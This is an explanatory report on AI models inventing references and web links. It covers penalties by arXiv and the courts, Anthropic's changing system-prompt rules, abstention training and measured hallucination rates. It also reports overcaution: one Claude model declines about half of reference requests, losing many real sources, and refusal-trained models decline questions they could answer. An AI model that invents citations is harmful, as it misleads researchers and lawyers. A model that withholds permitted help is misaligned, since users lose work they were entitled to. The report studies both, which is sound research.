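arXiv has adopted one of the strictest penalties. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. As 404 Media reported, his examples included hallucinated references and comments from the chatbot left in the text. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and also accepts complaints from readers, according to CERN Courier (2026).

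One objection, in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, is that arXiv cannot apply the rule consistently. The audits partly support this. Thousands of hallucinated references were reaching arXiv every month in 2025, many of them in papers whose other references were sound, and current detection tools would also flag many real works. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects honest authors from such mistakes, but it also means most hallucinated references will go unpunished.

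The number of submissions makes checking even harder. Gault (2026) reported that it had doubled in two years. In October, arXiv limited authors to two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026), but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month.

AI conferences have responded in different ways. The organisers of ICLR, one of the largest, announced in November 2025 that they treat hallucinated references as a breach of their code of ethics and reject papers that contain them. After GPTZero published its list of hallucinated citations in NeurIPS papers in January 2026, the NeurIPS organisers replied that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Both positions are defensible, since a single false entry may have no bearing on an experiment but does show that nobody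 checked that part of the paper.

Academic publishers generally hold authors responsible for model-generated content and act mostly after complaints. In 2025 the website Retraction Watch checked 18 citations in a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning and found that two-thirds did not exist or had serious errors. Springer Nature then retracted the book. In March 2026, He and Bu concluded in the journal *PNAS* that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the growth of AI-assisted writing.

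English courts rely on lawyers' existing duties. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. In the United States, one state changed its rules in 2026 to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). American penalties can go well beyond the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

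Editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule in August 2025 that lets administrators delete an unreviewed AI-generated article without the usual week of discussion. Nonexistent references are one of the signs that justify deletion. A dead link alone is not enough, since the page may once have existed.

### Do invented references come back?

Once a paper has cited a work that does not exist, a search engine may list that work. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of their unmatched references already had such entries, with a steep increase since 2024. A researcher who looks up a doubtful title there may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists, and so may an AI system that searches the web. Zhao and colleagues' audit has a similar weakness, because it accepted titles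 that several papers had cited.

Invented cases can also end up in legal databases. A judge who penalises a lawyer for citing them often quotes them in the ruling, which puts their names into the official record. UNC Law Library discusses how databases represent these cases. If a database doesn't clearly mark them as invented, a later search could return one without the judge's warning.

The evidence that invented references affect later models through training data is weaker. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers train models on the same open archives, so future models may learn today's invented references, but they did not measure this. An invented reference in a single paper probably has little effect, since models can rarely say who wrote a real paper that has few citations. The risk is greater for invented references that many people copy.

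Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reported that non-existent researchers with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen keep appearing in the academic record. Models may be learning these names from earlier output, but they could equally be favouring the same likely combinations independently. İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different references within one paper, where copying from other publications is an unlikely explanation. İlter suggests tracking individual hallucinated references through later papers, because a distinctive combination of title, authors and identifier would make a copy easy to recognise.

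## How have developers taught models to hold back?

Developers can reduce how often a model cites sources it does not know, mainly by writing rules about citations into the system prompt or by training the model to abstain. Training has had large measured effects on short factual questions. In 2025, a small OpenAI model made about a third as many errors as its predecessor, mostly by declining half the questions. There is much less evidence about references, and no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a rule about citations. A more cautious model also withholds real references along with invented ones.

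### Anthropic's changing rules on citations

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompt of 12 July 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained two rules about hallucination. Whenever Claude cited particular articles, papers or books, it had to tell the user that it had no access to search or a database and "may hallucinate citations". It also had to end its answers about very obscure subjects with a reminder that it might be hallucinating. The prompt described such information as "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", which resembles the singletons in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

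Both rules were still in the prompt of 22 November 2024. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic replaced the citation warning with a stricter rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a user asked for papers, books or articles on a niche topic, Claude had to describe what it knew about the topic without naming particular works, and explain that it could not share them without search or a database. Anthropic also extended the reminder about obscure subjects to very recent research. Claude had to recommend double-checking without sending the user to a particular website, which was sensible because the model might also invent the website.

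Neither rule appears in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 of 22 May 2025, less than three months later. The dated entries include no explanations. One plausible reason is that Anthropic began adding web search to Claude in March 2025, so in many chats it was no longer true that Claude had no access to search. Anthropic may also have judged that training had made the rules unnecessary.

| Date of prompt | Model | Rule about recalled sources or facts |
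|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Warn about possible hallucination whenever citing works |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Name no particular works on niche topics |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No rule about citations |
| February and April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | Admit to anything short of absolute certainty and suggest web search |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Admit to uncertainty and suggest web search |
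| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Also flag any URL, ID, figure, name or fact that Claude cannot verify, and don't guess |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Admit to uncertainty and suggest web search |

By February 2026 the prompts contained a general rule instead. If Claude was not "absolutely certain" that something it recalled was true and relevant, it had to say so and mention web search. Read literally, the rule covers almost every reference a model gives from memory. In Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule, a 100% confidence threshold would correspond to an infinite penalty for errors. In the June prompt, Anthropic asked only whether Claude was certain.

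Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, includes a rule for web addresses and other details that Claude cannot verify. The English text appears on a Korean page of the company's documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). If Claude cannot verify a URL, an ID, a specific figure, a name or a fact, it must say so where it states it. If it has "no real basis" for one, it must say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing". Claude may therefore share a doubtful memory with a caveat, but should not invent an answer.

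Anthropic publishes this prompt for chats without web search, where Claude cannot look up any address, so it is unclear what counts as a verified link. Read strictly, the rule would require a caveat on every link, even one to a famous newspaper's homepage. If a well-remembered address counts as verified, the rule depends on the model's ability to tell remembered addresses from invented ones.

Anthropic has not given this rule to all its models. The prompts dated 9 November 2026 in two pages of the documentation's Indonesian edition, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), contain only the general rule about uncertainty. Both, however, strictly ban recall for one kind of fact, the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child. If a parent asks for a dose and Claude cannot find the product's label, it must not give a number "from memory".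 This ban has the same form as the 2025 rule on niche works, but it covers answers that could injure an infant if wrong.

The prompts also contain the addresses of Anthropic's support and documentation sites, so Claude can copy them instead of recalling them. They include a different helpline for people with eating disorders, because the one Claude would otherwise suggest has closed. This method is reliable, but it only works for the few addresses that a developer can anticipate.

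### Did the rules change anything?

A system prompt makes some outputs more likely, but the model can still fail to follow it. Some rules are also harder to follow than others. A model can attach a warning to every citation without distinguishing real ones from invented ones. It can avoid naming works on niche topics only if it can identify those topics, which the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names suggest is feasible. Flagging only unverified addresses is harder because the model has to identify which ones it has made up.

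Anthropic's tests show that its prompts do affect other behaviour. For the system card (safety test report) of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with and without its app's system prompt and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved its handling of harmful requests. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that changes to the app's prompt largely dealt with weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

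There is no comparable experiment on citations. The history of Anthropic's prompts is a poor substitute because whenever the company changed its citation rules in 2025, it also changed the model. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic dropped the word "absolutely" from its rule on uncertainty while keeping the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, but it also rewrote much of the rest of the prompt. Naser's test of ten models had no comparison group without the instruction to cite only papers the models were confident exist, so it can't show whether that instruction helped.

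Published rates may not describe Claude with these rules in place. According to Anthropic's current index page, *System prompts*, the published prompts apply to some chats with web search turned off, other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Researchers usually run large tests through an API, so a user of the Claude app could get more warnings, or fewer references, than a test of the same model would suggest.

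Experiments on short factual questions show that one sentence in a prompt can change how often a model abstains. Kalai and colleagues got fewer abstentions when they asked a model for its best guess, and more when they stated a penalty for errors. Researchers could test a citation rule the same way, by sending one model the same requests with and without it. They would need to count real references as well as hallucinated ones, because a rule can reduce hallucinations simply by making the model cite less.

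### The rule against guessing addresses

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a separate system prompt. Anthropic does not publish it, which the programmer Willison (2026) regrets, but users have captured copies. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy from 9 December 2025, has a rule near the top that Claude must "NEVER generate or guess URLs" unless it is confident that the URLs are for helping the user with programming. Claude may also use URLs from the user's messages or local files.

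The exception is wide because it requires confidence only that a link would help a programmer, not that the link exists. It would allow a guessed address for a software manual, which is probably the kind of link programmers request most from Claude Code. The rule also doesn't cover invented package names, which are the more obvious risk in a tool that writes and installs code.

nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) takes the rule's prominent position and capital letters as a sign that it works against a strong tendency in the model, but calls its explanations conjectures. Security may be another reason. The rule directly follows an instruction about hacking tools, and a program that can open pages and run commands can do more damage with a wrong address than a chatbot can.

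The rule still appears in *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy from early 2026 on ironblue.pages.dev, but it is unclear whether it was later removed. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had deleted more than 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations would be unlikely to reveal an increase in invented links. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar argues in the article that strict rules once prevented the worst mistakes but often conflicted with one another or with the user's wishes, and that newer models can rely on judgement. His examples of deleted rules concern code comments and planning documents, and he does not mention web addresses.

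Less than six weeks later, Anthropic added the sentence about unverified URLs to the chat prompt for Fable 5.1. The company was evidently not ready to leave URLs to the model's judgement everywhere. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes how prompts have to adapt as models and products change. This may explain these reversals better than a steady trend towards fewer rules.

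### What the companies say they want

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks the outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer.

On this ranking, a hallucinated reference with a warning is worse than no reference. Anthropic's 2024 rule led to that worse outcome whenever Claude cited a work that did not exist, whereas the 2025 rule aimed for no answer on niche topics. But the ranking has no numbers, so it does not determine when a model should risk giving a doubtful reference. Suppose a real reference with a warning earns 0.8 points, no reference earns 0 and a hallucinated one with a warning loses 2. The model should then give a doubtful reference only if the chance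 that it is real exceeds 2/2.8, or about 71%. If a hallucinated reference loses only 0.8 points, because the reader will check it anyway, the threshold falls to 50%.

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and also lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. A standard warning on every citation fits neither aim well, because it casts as much doubt on a famous textbook as on an invented article.

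Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are narrower. They prohibit factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, so a hallucinated paper about medieval trade would not break them. The December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models is more relevant. Google trained those models to avoid making up facts when answering without sources, and to acknowledge when they could not answer a question.

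### How abstention training works

To teach a model to abstain, developers first have to find out what it does not know. This differs between models, so they cannot simply reuse a list of hard questions. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a way to automate the search:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have the model write a factual question about it.
2. Have the model answer the question several times.
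3. Have the model grade each answer for accuracy, using the passage as the key, and for how informative it is.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and train the model to give it in reply to that question.

For example, the passage might come from a paper on noise in hospital wards, and the question might be who wrote it. If the model keeps naming the wrong people, Meta trains it to say that it doesn't know. Meta wanted the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, and deliberately avoided using this stage to add facts.

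Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they learn them. An expert's example answer could therefore do harm if it cites an obscure paper, because a model that does not know the paper may learn to produce references it cannot recall.

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without written refusals. The model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model answers two questions eight times each:

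| | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question: number of answers | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Score relative to the average | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | |
| Easy question: number of answers | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Score relative to the average | +0.375 | −0.625 | −1.625 | |

Training makes abstaining more likely on the hard question, where it scores above the average, and less likely on the easy one. The same three scores therefore push the model towards answering what it knows and declining the rest.

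Wei and colleagues (2025) used this scheme in *TruthRL*. Across four sets of factual questions, it produced 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not distinguish abstentions from errors. But a 1-point penalty is mild enough that guessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and few readers would accept a bibliography in which nearly half of the doubtful entries were invented.

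Human feedback can undo some of this work. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined the kind of preference data developers use for post-training and found that human raters were biased against answers that express uncertainty. Training on such ratings can reward a model for sounding confident.

References are also harder to grade than trivia questions, which come with answer keys. To check a reference, software has to search databases that lack many real works. If it treats every unmatched title as invented, training will penalize the model for citing real but obscure books and reports. The model might then learn to cite only famous journal articles.

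### Measured effects of training

In November 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on a set of difficult factual questions and was much more likely to admit uncertainty. Anthropic's example was a question about the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, to which the desired reply was that the model wasn't sure.

Google's report on Gemini gives a cleaner comparison, because Google tested Gemini Pro with and without the training aimed at factual accuracy. With the training, the share of responses containing factual errors fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. On questions that had no valid answer, the model acknowledged the problem 69.3% of the time, up from 0%. The training combined several methods, so it is unclear how much of the fall in errors came from abstention.

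OpenAI's results from August 2025 show most clearly how abstention trades answers for errors. They cover SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, without web access:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini's share of correct answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. Of the questions it attempted, it got 46% right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared small models from the same two generations. Developers usually change many things between models, but the similar shares of correct answers suggest that GPT-5-thinking-mini had no more knowledge than o4-mini and instead declined more of the questions it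 would have got wrong.

The larger GPT-5-thinking changed far less relative to o3. It declined only about one question in twenty, and 40% of its answers were wrong. But when OpenAI asked the models for longer, open-ended factual text, such as biographies, GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, even without browsing. In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail without refusing to reply, which may be easier to learn than saying "I don't know".

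In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses.

### Why abstention may not carry over to references

None of these tests measured citations, and models that hold back on trivia may not hold back on references. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions in the later test by Kalai and colleagues, whereas GPT-5.5 almost never declined a request for a reference in the biomedical test, even when it had to invent one. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, though both come from the same developer and roughly the same period.

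The form of the request probably explains part of the difference. A request for papers on a topic has many possible answers, so the model can always produce something that looks suitable. Users also tend to ask for a fixed number of papers. If a user asks for eight and the model can accurately cite only three, it would have to stop partway through the list, which training it to decline trivia questions doesn't teach.

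Claude's behaviour also suggests that the wording of a prompt affects whether a model holds back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely abstained in the biomedical test, but gave no specific references for most of the questions about rosacea. Both tests covered medicine, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to fully explain the difference. The biomedical researchers asked for references directly, which a model may treat as a reason to supply them.

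Developers could apply the same procedure to bibliographic questions and reward short, accurate lists. Until they report results for references separately, a better SimpleQA score is only indirect evidence that a model invents fewer papers.

### The price of caution

The biomedical test gives a rough idea of how many real references can be lost when a model abstains. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time, while Opus 4.6 almost never did. The newer model's share of unfindable references was 8.3 percentage points lower, but its share of verified ones was 42.8 points lower, a loss of about five verified references for each unfindable one avoided.

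The value of that trade-off depends on how harmful an invented reference is. If a verified reference earns 1 point and a hallucinated one loses 5.2, the two models score about equally. A lawyer who risks a fine might prefer Opus 4.8, whereas a student who looks up every title in a library catalogue would do better with Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.8 was also not good at withholding the right references. Ideal abstention would have removed mainly the invented ones, yet the references it still gave were no more reliable than those from Opus 4.6.

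Training on refusals can cause the same problem. Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, taught a small Llama 2 model to decline trivia questions it had answered unreliably. The model then declined most questions it could not answer reliably, but after training on written refusals alone, it also declined some that it could. Training it to prefer good answers over bad ones reduced these unnecessary refusals.

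Withholding references is least useful for well-known works, because models recall the most-cited papers best. It would remove useful references and hardly any invented ones. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this problem by applying only to niche topics. Its weakness was that people who ask about a niche topic often need the titles most and have the fewest other ways to find them.

Warnings avoid this loss because the user still gets the reference, but they are useful only if they help readers decide what to check. Suppose a model gives 100 references and 18 are hallucinated, as with GPT-4 in 2023. Putting a warning on all 100 wouldn't help the reader choose. Now suppose the warnings cover 72% of the hallucinated references and 10% of the real ones, which is how the better probe of Obeso and colleagues performed on made-up details in general. About 21 references would carry a warning, and 13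 of them would be hallucinated, compared with only five of the 79 without a warning. The reader could find most of the hallucinated references by checking about a fifth of the list, but eight real works would also carry warnings, and a hurried reader might drop them.

In an experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Even with the first-person wording, people still accepted some wrong answers.

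A permanent notice is easier to overlook. ChatGPT's interface has long carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and lawyers have continued to file citations it made up. The court cases do not prove that such notices are useless, because nobody counts the people who read one and checked their sources. But because the notice never changes, a lawyer cannot use it to decide which of ten cases to look up.

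## Does web search stop models from inventing links?

Web search makes invented sources much rarer but does not eliminate them. In a test of ten search systems from 2024 and 2025, between 3% and 13% of the links were probably hallucinated. A product can prevent most such links by having software, rather than the model, copy each address from the search results. Neither method ensures that a source supports the sentence that cites it, and in several tests citations with this problem were more common than invented ones.

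### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with search whether noise in hospital wards harms patients' sleep. According to the developer guides of OpenAI and Google, their systems work in roughly these steps:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it answers from its weights alone.
2. It writes one or more queries, such as "hospital noise sleep study".
3. The search engine returns a list of results, usually with a title, an address and a short extract, or snippet, for each.
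4. Some models then open a few of the pages and search within them.
5. Software adds the retrieved text to the model's context, the text from which it computes the next token.
6. The model writes an answer, and the product attaches citations to parts of it.

A model with web search can still draw on what it learned in training at several points. *Retrieved but Not Read* reports that Kale (2026) found four models searched for only 87.5–93.9% of the questions that required it. Even after a search, the model's weights influence every token. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared individual claims in chatbots' answers with the pages the chatbots had retrieved. The answers mixed evidence from cited pages, evidence from retrieved pages that they did not cite, and material from the model's memory, so a reader cannot tell from the links where each sentence came from.

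### Typing an address or pointing to a source

In the simplest design, the model writes the address itself as part of the answer. Suppose the third search result is a report whose address ends in "ward-noise-88317". The model has this string in its context, so copying it is much easier than recalling it from training, but it still has to generate the address token by token. It could swap two digits or write a tidier ending, such as "hospital-noise-report". If the address has 20 tokens and the model copies each one correctly with probability 0.999, the chance that the whole address is right is

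0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

so about one link in 50 would be wrong. The model could also add a link to a page that was never among the results.

In the other design, the model writes only a pointer, such as "source 3", and software inserts the address of the third result, so the model can't misspell it. The software can also detect a pointer to source 9 when there are only five sources, and drop the citation. But if the model points to source 2 by mistake, the reader gets a working link to the wrong page.

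A sample response in Google's documentation, to the question of who won the 2024 European football championship, shows how this works. The response includes a numbered list of retrieved pages, with Al Jazeera as 0 and UEFA as 1. A second list matches segments of the answer to these pages. Characters 0 to 85, which state that Spain won, are matched to page 0. Characters 86 to 210, about Spain's record number of titles, are matched to pages 0 and 1. Software can then turn each page number into a link.

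Google also has a format that puts the address directly into a note attached to the cited words, and OpenAI's search tool returns similar notes. Each note gives a page's address and title, and where the cited passage appears in the answer. This saves developers a step, but they cannot tell from the format alone whether software copied the address or the model wrote it.

Anthropic's Citations feature can cite a single sentence in a document that a developer supplies. Anthropic's *Citations* gives the example of a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Software first splits the document into sentences, the first of which runs from character 0 to 20, including the space after it. When asked what colour the grass is, the model answers "green" and marks the first sentence as its source in a fixed internal format. Software converts this mark into the document's number and the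 positions 0 and 20, then copies the sentence from the document, so the model never has to write out the quotation. Willison compares this with "Deterministic Quoting", an earlier design by Matt Yeung in which software copies quotations so that the model cannot alter them.

In May 2026, Anthropic still described citations in its documentation as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism. Anthropic says in a separate guide that the citations feature won't cite documents or locations the developer did not provide.

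A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong evidence. If the model cited "The sky is blue" for a claim about the colour of grass, the pointer would work, but the source would not support the claim. Pointers also do not prevent dead links, because a search index may list a page that has since disappeared. OpenAI offers developers a mode that uses only stored results, without live access to the web. Unless the product blocks it, the model can also type an address into its answer outside the citation system.

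### Dead links in ten search systems

Rao and colleagues measured how often links from search systems fail. They used answers that DRBench's creators had already collected for 100 research questions, some in Chinese and some in English. Two of the ten systems that produced the answers were deep research agents, and the other eight answered after a single search. As before, a link counts as hallucinated if it does not resolve and the Wayback Machine has no copy of the page.

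| System | Links | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
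| GPT-4o-mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report a sample of 53,090 links, but the ten systems in the table add up to 23,269. The larger number is probably the total for all 23 systems in the benchmark. They excluded 13 systems, including three whose links were all classed as hallucinated, because they suspected that those systems had not searched the web. The range of 3–13% therefore covers products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may be too low for the market as a whole.

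Several of the samples are small. GPT-4.1's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 7.7%. Newer models have also replaced every system in the table, so these 2025 rates may not hold for current products.

### Google's agent and OpenAI's agent

Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight single-search systems. Google's agent accounts for the whole difference. It supplied 73% of the agents' links and about 91% of their hallucinated ones. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the single-search average.

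Agents also cite far more pages, so even a low hallucination rate can produce several bad links in one report. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, of which about 15 were hallucinated. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which one or two were hallucinated. GPT-4.1-mini hallucinated links at twice the rate of OpenAI's agent, but it gave only three links per question, so roughly one answer in five would contain a hallucinated link.

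The best evidence that long research can raise the rate of invented links comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hallucinated 4.8% of its links after a single search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that a model that combines many retrieved pages may blend their addresses into new ones. They also suggest that OpenAI may have avoided this by allowing links only to pages its agent had opened. They could not test either idea without access to the products' internal workings.

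Another possible cause is that some of the tested links were forwarding addresses that had expired. In Google's sample response about the football championship, the list of sources contains addresses on one of Google's own domains, which presumably forward readers to Al Jazeera and UEFA. The Wayback Machine is unlikely to hold copies of such addresses, so the test would probably have counted expired ones as hallucinated even though the pages behind them were real.

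### What stale links reveal about retrieval

Rao and colleagues treat stale links as a sign that a system really searched. Stale links made up 61–65% of dead links for the two Claude models and OpenAI's agent, 28% for Google's agent, 15–19% for the two single-search Gemini models and 0% for the other four OpenAI models.

However, a model can also recall an address from its training data that has since gone dead, so a stale link is only weak evidence of retrieval. The four OpenAI models had about 109 dead links between them, and the archive held none of those pages. This is hard to explain, because an ageing search index and a model working from memory should both have produced some stale links. One possible explanation is a fault in the data. For example, if each address had picked up a stray character or a tracking code, the archive might not have recognised it even if the page had once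 existed.

The archive's flaws can push the estimate either way. Suppose a system produces 100 dead links, of which 40 were invented and 60 led to real pages that have since disappeared. If the archive saved only 45 of those 60 pages, the test counts 55 links as hallucinated, which is 15 too many. Now suppose the archive also saved pages at ten of the invented addresses, because some websites return a generic page for every request. The test then counts those ten links as stale, and the estimate drops to 45. With more of these generic pages and fewer gaps in the archive, the estimate could fall below 40. The archive's coverage also varies between languages and types of site, so the test could overestimate hallucinated links for one system and underestimate them for another.

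### Differences between fields

For a second test, Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. This produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was lowest for business, at 5.4%, and highest for theology, at 11.4%. The three models differed most in medicine:

| Model | All fields | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
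| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 17.4% |

These rates are weak evidence about whether models invent links. Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' records rather than from the text of the answers. For OpenAI, they used the list of all pages the model had consulted, which OpenAI keeps distinct from the shorter list of pages it cites. A dead address in such a list most likely came from the search engine. The second test also gives only the share of links that failed to resolve, without separating hallucinated links from stale ones.

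The differences between fields probably have more to do with websites. Rao and colleagues point out that medical organisations often move or replace pages when guidelines change. These changes cannot explain why Claude's rate in medicine was three times Gemini's, since both answered the same questions. The search engines behind the two models may return different sites, or some sites may block automated checks more often than others.

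The rates also depend on how links are counted. GPT-5.1's rate would have been 10.4% without its 15,273 links to the discussion site Reddit, which Rao and colleagues assumed to work. They later ran an experiment on link checking with a fifth of the questions and a different program to classify links. The starting rates in that experiment were 16.0% for GPT-5.1, 6.1% for Gemini and 4.9% for Claude, which had previously had the highest rate.

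### A test with news articles

An earlier test produced much worse results. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a comparison of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

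The AI search tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Gemini and Grok 3 gave invented or dead links more than half the time, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*. TechStory reported that 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. The tools also linked to copies of articles on other sites, such as Yahoo News. Agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations.

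Grok 3's 77% and the 3–13% of Rao and colleagues measure different things. A system that answers a research question can cite whichever pages it finds, but in the Tow Center test only one article was correct, and some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers. When a tool could not find the article, it seldom declined to answer, so it usually had to supply the requested address without a source to copy it from. The test also did not use an archive to separate invented addresses from dead ones. It is still a useful record of what happened in early 2025 when retrieval failed and the model answered anyway.

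### Search and medical references in 2026

No one seems to have published a comparable test of links from the models of late 2026. The closest evidence concerns references in medicine. Shin and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search switched on, and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises their medRxiv preprint. Of the references, 11.5% were problematic for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude and 29.6% for Gemini.

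Only 0.6% of these errors were pure fabrications. That is 6 to 14 invented references out of 8,050, depending on how many references each model contributed, or less than 0.2%. In the biomedical test described earlier, which did not use search, researchers could not find 14.5% of GPT-5.5's references or 21% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The two tests used different prompts and definitions, but the gap is so large that search very probably accounts for much of it.

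Another 77% of the errors were "misattributions", in which a reference's PubMed number belonged to a different article. A reference with the wrong number can still name a real paper that supports the claim, so this fault differs from the one Yesil Science describes, in which real papers are cited for claims they never made. PubMed numbers its articles roughly in sequence, so almost any number in the right range leads to some article. A model that makes up or miscopies a number will usually produce a working link. If Shin and colleagues also put references with invented titles and working numbers in this group, 0.6% understates how common fabrications were.

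Wrong numbers are what one would expect if the models generated the identifiers themselves. Software that copied each PubMed number from the search result along with the title would have avoided most of these errors. Models without search do much better on well-known works. With search, the error rate did not differ significantly between topics with large and small literatures (p = 0.052), but this is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that it is poor evidence that the topics were equally difficult.

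The number of references a user requests still matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, also on cardiology, found no hallucinated references from ChatGPT-5 or any of the other tools in lists of up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 hallucinated ten references, 17% of those it gave. All ten came after the eleventh entry, and nine were on a new and broad topic, for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. ChatGPT-5 may have used up the papers it had found and filled the remaining places from memory.

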